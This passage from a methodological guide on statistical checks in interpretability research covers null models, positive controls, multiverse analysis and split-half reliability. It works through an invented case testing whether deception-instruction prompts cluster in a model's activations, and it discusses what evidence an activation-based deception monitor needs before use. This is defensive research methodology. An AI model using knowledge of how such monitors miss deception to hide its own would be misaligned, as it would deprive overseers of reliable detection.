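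The rerun has to include every selection the researcher made. If the published figure shows the best of 32 layers, the researcher should pick the best of 32 layers in each null data set too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) follows Gröger and colleagues in doing this, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does it for features. In the latter, the most selective feature differed by 31.55 between two sets of prompts, while the largest difference in each of 200 shuffled versions averaged 1.43. Testing each layer separately with a Bonferroni correction is also valid, but with 32 layers, reaching the corrected threshold requires at least 639 null data sets.

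Some researchers report how many standard deviations a result lies from the null average. This needs fewer null data sets but more assumptions. Quigley used ten null data sets and set the threshold at three standard deviations. If the null results are normally distributed, that threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02 rather than the usual 0.003, because ten values give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The real result also varies with the sample. Two subsets of the same embeddings differed by three null standard deviations, so Quigley treats any result within about seven standard deviations of the null average as provisional.

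### Step 5: Check that the test could have succeeded

A negative result means little if the test would have missed the structure. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions in OLMo-3-7B lay within a subspace built from moral concepts, using the token just before the model's answer. Even held-out moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47 at that token, below the random threshold of 0.557, so a low score for the refusal direction would not have shown that refusal is unrelated to morality.

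The moral directions served as a positive control, a case where the structure should be present. If the control does no better than the null model, the researcher should change the measurement before interpreting anything else. For a clustering test, the researcher can shift half of a simulated cloud of points by known distances and find the smallest shift the test detects.

Collecting more data doesn't always help. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B already refused 83 to 100 percent of the harmful prompts, so refusals could not increase much. A calculation from the existing results showed that no feasible number of extra prompts would give a useful estimate.

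### Step 6: Repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices

In 2016, Steegen and others introduced multiverse analysis in psychology, where the researcher repeats an analysis with every reasonable combination of data-processing choices. For example, four layers, two ways of pooling tokens, three corrections for dominant coordinates and two distance measures give 48 analyses. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) brought the method to machine learning and found that claims about which training algorithm works best depend heavily on the learning rate.

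The researcher should list the choices before seeing the results and include only defensible ones, which rules out, for example, an average dominated by first tokens. All the analyses must estimate the same quantity. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that otherwise the spread of results mixes uncertainty with changes in the question. Silhouette scores from a map and from the full space therefore belong in separate sets.

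A useful report gives the median result, the range, the share of analyses that support the claim, and the choices that change the result most. A specification curve shows all of this in one figure by sorting the results by size and marking the choices behind each. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) displays 960 combinations this way. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that current reporting styles make it too hard to examine individual analyses, and mentions a political science study with 3.6 billion analyses.

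The share of supporting analyses isn't a probability. Adding ten random seeds for k-means would multiply the number of analyses by ten without testing any new assumption. To get a p-value, the researcher can run all 48 analyses on each null data set and compare the median result from the real data with the medians from the null data sets.

Gan and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for clustering and projection on tabular data. They repeated each analysis 100 times with random subsets of the data or added noise. They compared groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Most pairs of clustering methods scored only about 0.5, as did clusters computed after different projections. When the data changed slightly, k-means with carefully chosen starting centres and one spectral method were the most stable on average,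 but the ranking varied between datasets. In most projections, noise changed many points' nearest neighbours.

Stability also depended on whether they measured neighbours or clusters. A deep autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the data, kept the most consistent neighbours of any projection method but gave the least consistent clusters. A stable result can still be wrong. On a breast cancer dataset, the clusters found after projection were moderately stable but had no relation to the known classes. Network activations may behave differently from these tabular datasets, but a biased method can return the same artefact every time.

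### Step 7: Test directions on split halves and new sources

To test a direction, the researcher can divide the examples into two halves, compute the direction separately in each, and take the cosine between the two. If each estimate is the true direction plus independent noise that averages out over n examples, the expected cosine is about

r = n / (n + κ),

where κ is the noise in a single example relative to the signal, both as squared lengths.

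The results from Scherbakov and colleagues' study of 1,036 concept vectors fit this formula well. With eight stories on each side, the agreement between two estimates was about 0.43, which gives a κ of about 10.6. The formula then predicts an agreement of 0.92 for 128 stories, and they measured 0.91 to 0.93. Researchers can therefore use a small pilot to estimate how much data a study needs. Here, an agreement of 0.95 would require about 200 stories on each side. For 500 stories, the formula predicts 0.98, but the measured value was above 0.99, probably because that comparison kept stories with the same premise together, which cancelled some of the noise.

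Two halves of a dataset from the same source also share that source's peculiarities. Two language models had written the stories, and vectors computed from one writer's stories had a cosine of only about 0.87 with those computed from the other's. Sampling noise can explain very little of that gap, so the vectors had probably picked up the writer's style. This barely affected classification, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993 on the other writer's stories. That may be acceptable to a researcher who only wants a detector, but one who compares angles between concepts should average over several sources.

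How the direction is computed matters too. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits its data into halves with different topics. In one model's English data, agreement between the halves was 0.86 for directions computed as differences between averages, but only 0.52 for the weights of linear probes, probably because many different sets of weights can classify the same examples well.

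### Step 8: Limit the claim to what the tests covered

Researchers should name the model, layer, inputs and distance measure in the final claim, and state which rival explanations remain. To claim that the network uses the structure, they also need an intervention with its own controls. They should report failed checks too, since a reader who sees only the successful ones can't judge how much selection took place.

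### An invented case: do deceptive prompts form a cluster?

In an invented example, a team writes 300 prompts that tell a model to deceive a customer and 300 that tell it to be honest. The team records the last token's activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, at each of 32 layers. At layer 20, the deceptive prompts form a separate group in a UMAP plot, with a silhouette score of 0.60. The team drafts the claim that deceptive prompts form their own cluster.

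The team first predicts that, if the cluster is real, held-out activations should show two peaks along the direction that separates the two groups, because few activations should lie between the groups in the full space. A single peak would count against the claim.

The team then reads the prompts and finds that the deceptive ones average 46 tokens and the honest ones 31, and that most of the deceptive ones contain the phrase "without telling them". The team rewrites the prompts as 300 pairs, each matched on topic and length, and sets half of the pairs aside.

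In the full space, the original groups had a silhouette score of only 0.04, which is inconclusive because real clusters in high dimensions can also score low. Along the separating direction, the groups were 3.2 standard deviations apart, with two clear peaks. Matching them for length and wording reduced the distance to 1.7 standard deviations and left one peak, so length and wording had produced much of the original separation. A classifier was still right 80 percent of the time on the matched groups.

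Next, the team compares the result with two null models. For the first, they randomly swap the labels within pairs and repeat the search over all 32 layers. None of 99 shuffled versions separates the groups as well as the real labels do, so p = 0.01. For the second, they test 20 untrained networks, and none matches the trained one, so p = 0.048. The activations therefore contain information about deception that chance and the network's architecture don't explain.

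To test the cluster itself, the team simulates normally distributed data with the same covariance as the real data. It does this in the first 50 principal components because there are far fewer prompts than dimensions, so the test could miss a cluster in the other directions. K-means finds a split at least as strong as the one in the real data in 31 of 99 simulations, so p = 0.32. To check that the test can detect a cluster, the team plants two groups 3 standard deviations apart, and the test detects them nearly every time.

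The team then runs 48 combinations of layer, pooling, correction and method of finding the direction. The separation ranges from 0.9 to 2.1 standard deviations, with a median of 1.6. The groups differ in all 48 analyses, but are more than 2 standard deviations apart in only three. Directions from the two halves of the data agree at 0.88. On prompts by a different writer, the separation falls to 1.2.

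The gap could still come from the choice of prompts, because the team collected only clear cases of deception and honesty and left out everything in between. So the team adds prompts that ask for exaggeration, omission or a white lie. The activations for these prompts fall between the two groups, as they would if deception varied by degree.

The team drops the cluster claim and instead reports that activations in the middle layers of this model partly distinguish instructions to deceive from matched honest ones, and that the difference looks gradual. It did not intervene on the activations, so it makes no claim about whether the model uses this information.

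### Objections to this much checking

The most practical objection to these checks is the amount of computation they need. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that most of them don't require retraining the model. Shuffling labels reuses stored activations, a partly reinitialised network needs only new forward passes, and 20 null data sets can be enough. This is convincing for probes and averaged directions, but less so for sparse autoencoders, because each null network needs a newly trained autoencoder. Combining the checks also multiplies the work, since running 48 analyses on each of 20 null data sets takes 960 runs. A researcher without enough computing power for that could run the null models for only the main analysis and a few of the most different alternatives.

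Others worry that strict tests would discourage exploration. The paper says its framework isn't meant for work that generates hypotheses. An unexpected island in a map can be worth publishing without a p-value if the authors call it exploratory. But anyone who wants to rely on it or cite it as established should first test it on new data, because the data that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it.

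A third view is that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper responds that many better methods, such as probes with limited capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It responds similarly to engineers who judge an explanation only by its usefulness, because a benchmark without a null model can also give a high score to an explanation of nothing. Better methods do reduce the number of checks needed, however. For example, an analysis that doesn't use UMAP doesn't need to be checked for clusters that UMAP has split.

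### Stricter demands for larger decisions

The amount of checking should depend on what people will do with the finding. The following scale is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Use of the finding | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | An exploratory label and a list of the settings tried |
| Publishing a claim about what a model represents | Steps 1 to 8 |
| Running a monitor or changing a model's training | Also a registered test on realistic data, error rates at the chosen threshold, and a controlled intervention if the model will change |
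| Arguing that a model is safe to release | Also a repeat by an independent team, positive controls for the dangerous behaviour, and supporting evidence that doesn't rely on geometry |

The invented case shows why a significant result isn't enough to justify using a monitor. With the groups 1.7 standard deviations apart, a threshold that catches 90 percent of deceptive prompts also flags 34 percent of honest ones. If one prompt in a thousand is deceptive, only about one in 375 flagged prompts is deceptive. That rate might be acceptable if a flag triggers a second automated check, but not if it blocks the user.

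Evidence that a model is safe should meet a higher standard than evidence that it is dangerous. A false alarm usually wastes time and money, while false reassurance could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Before reporting that a model's activations show no sign of deception, a developer should therefore show that the same test detects deception in models trained to deceive.
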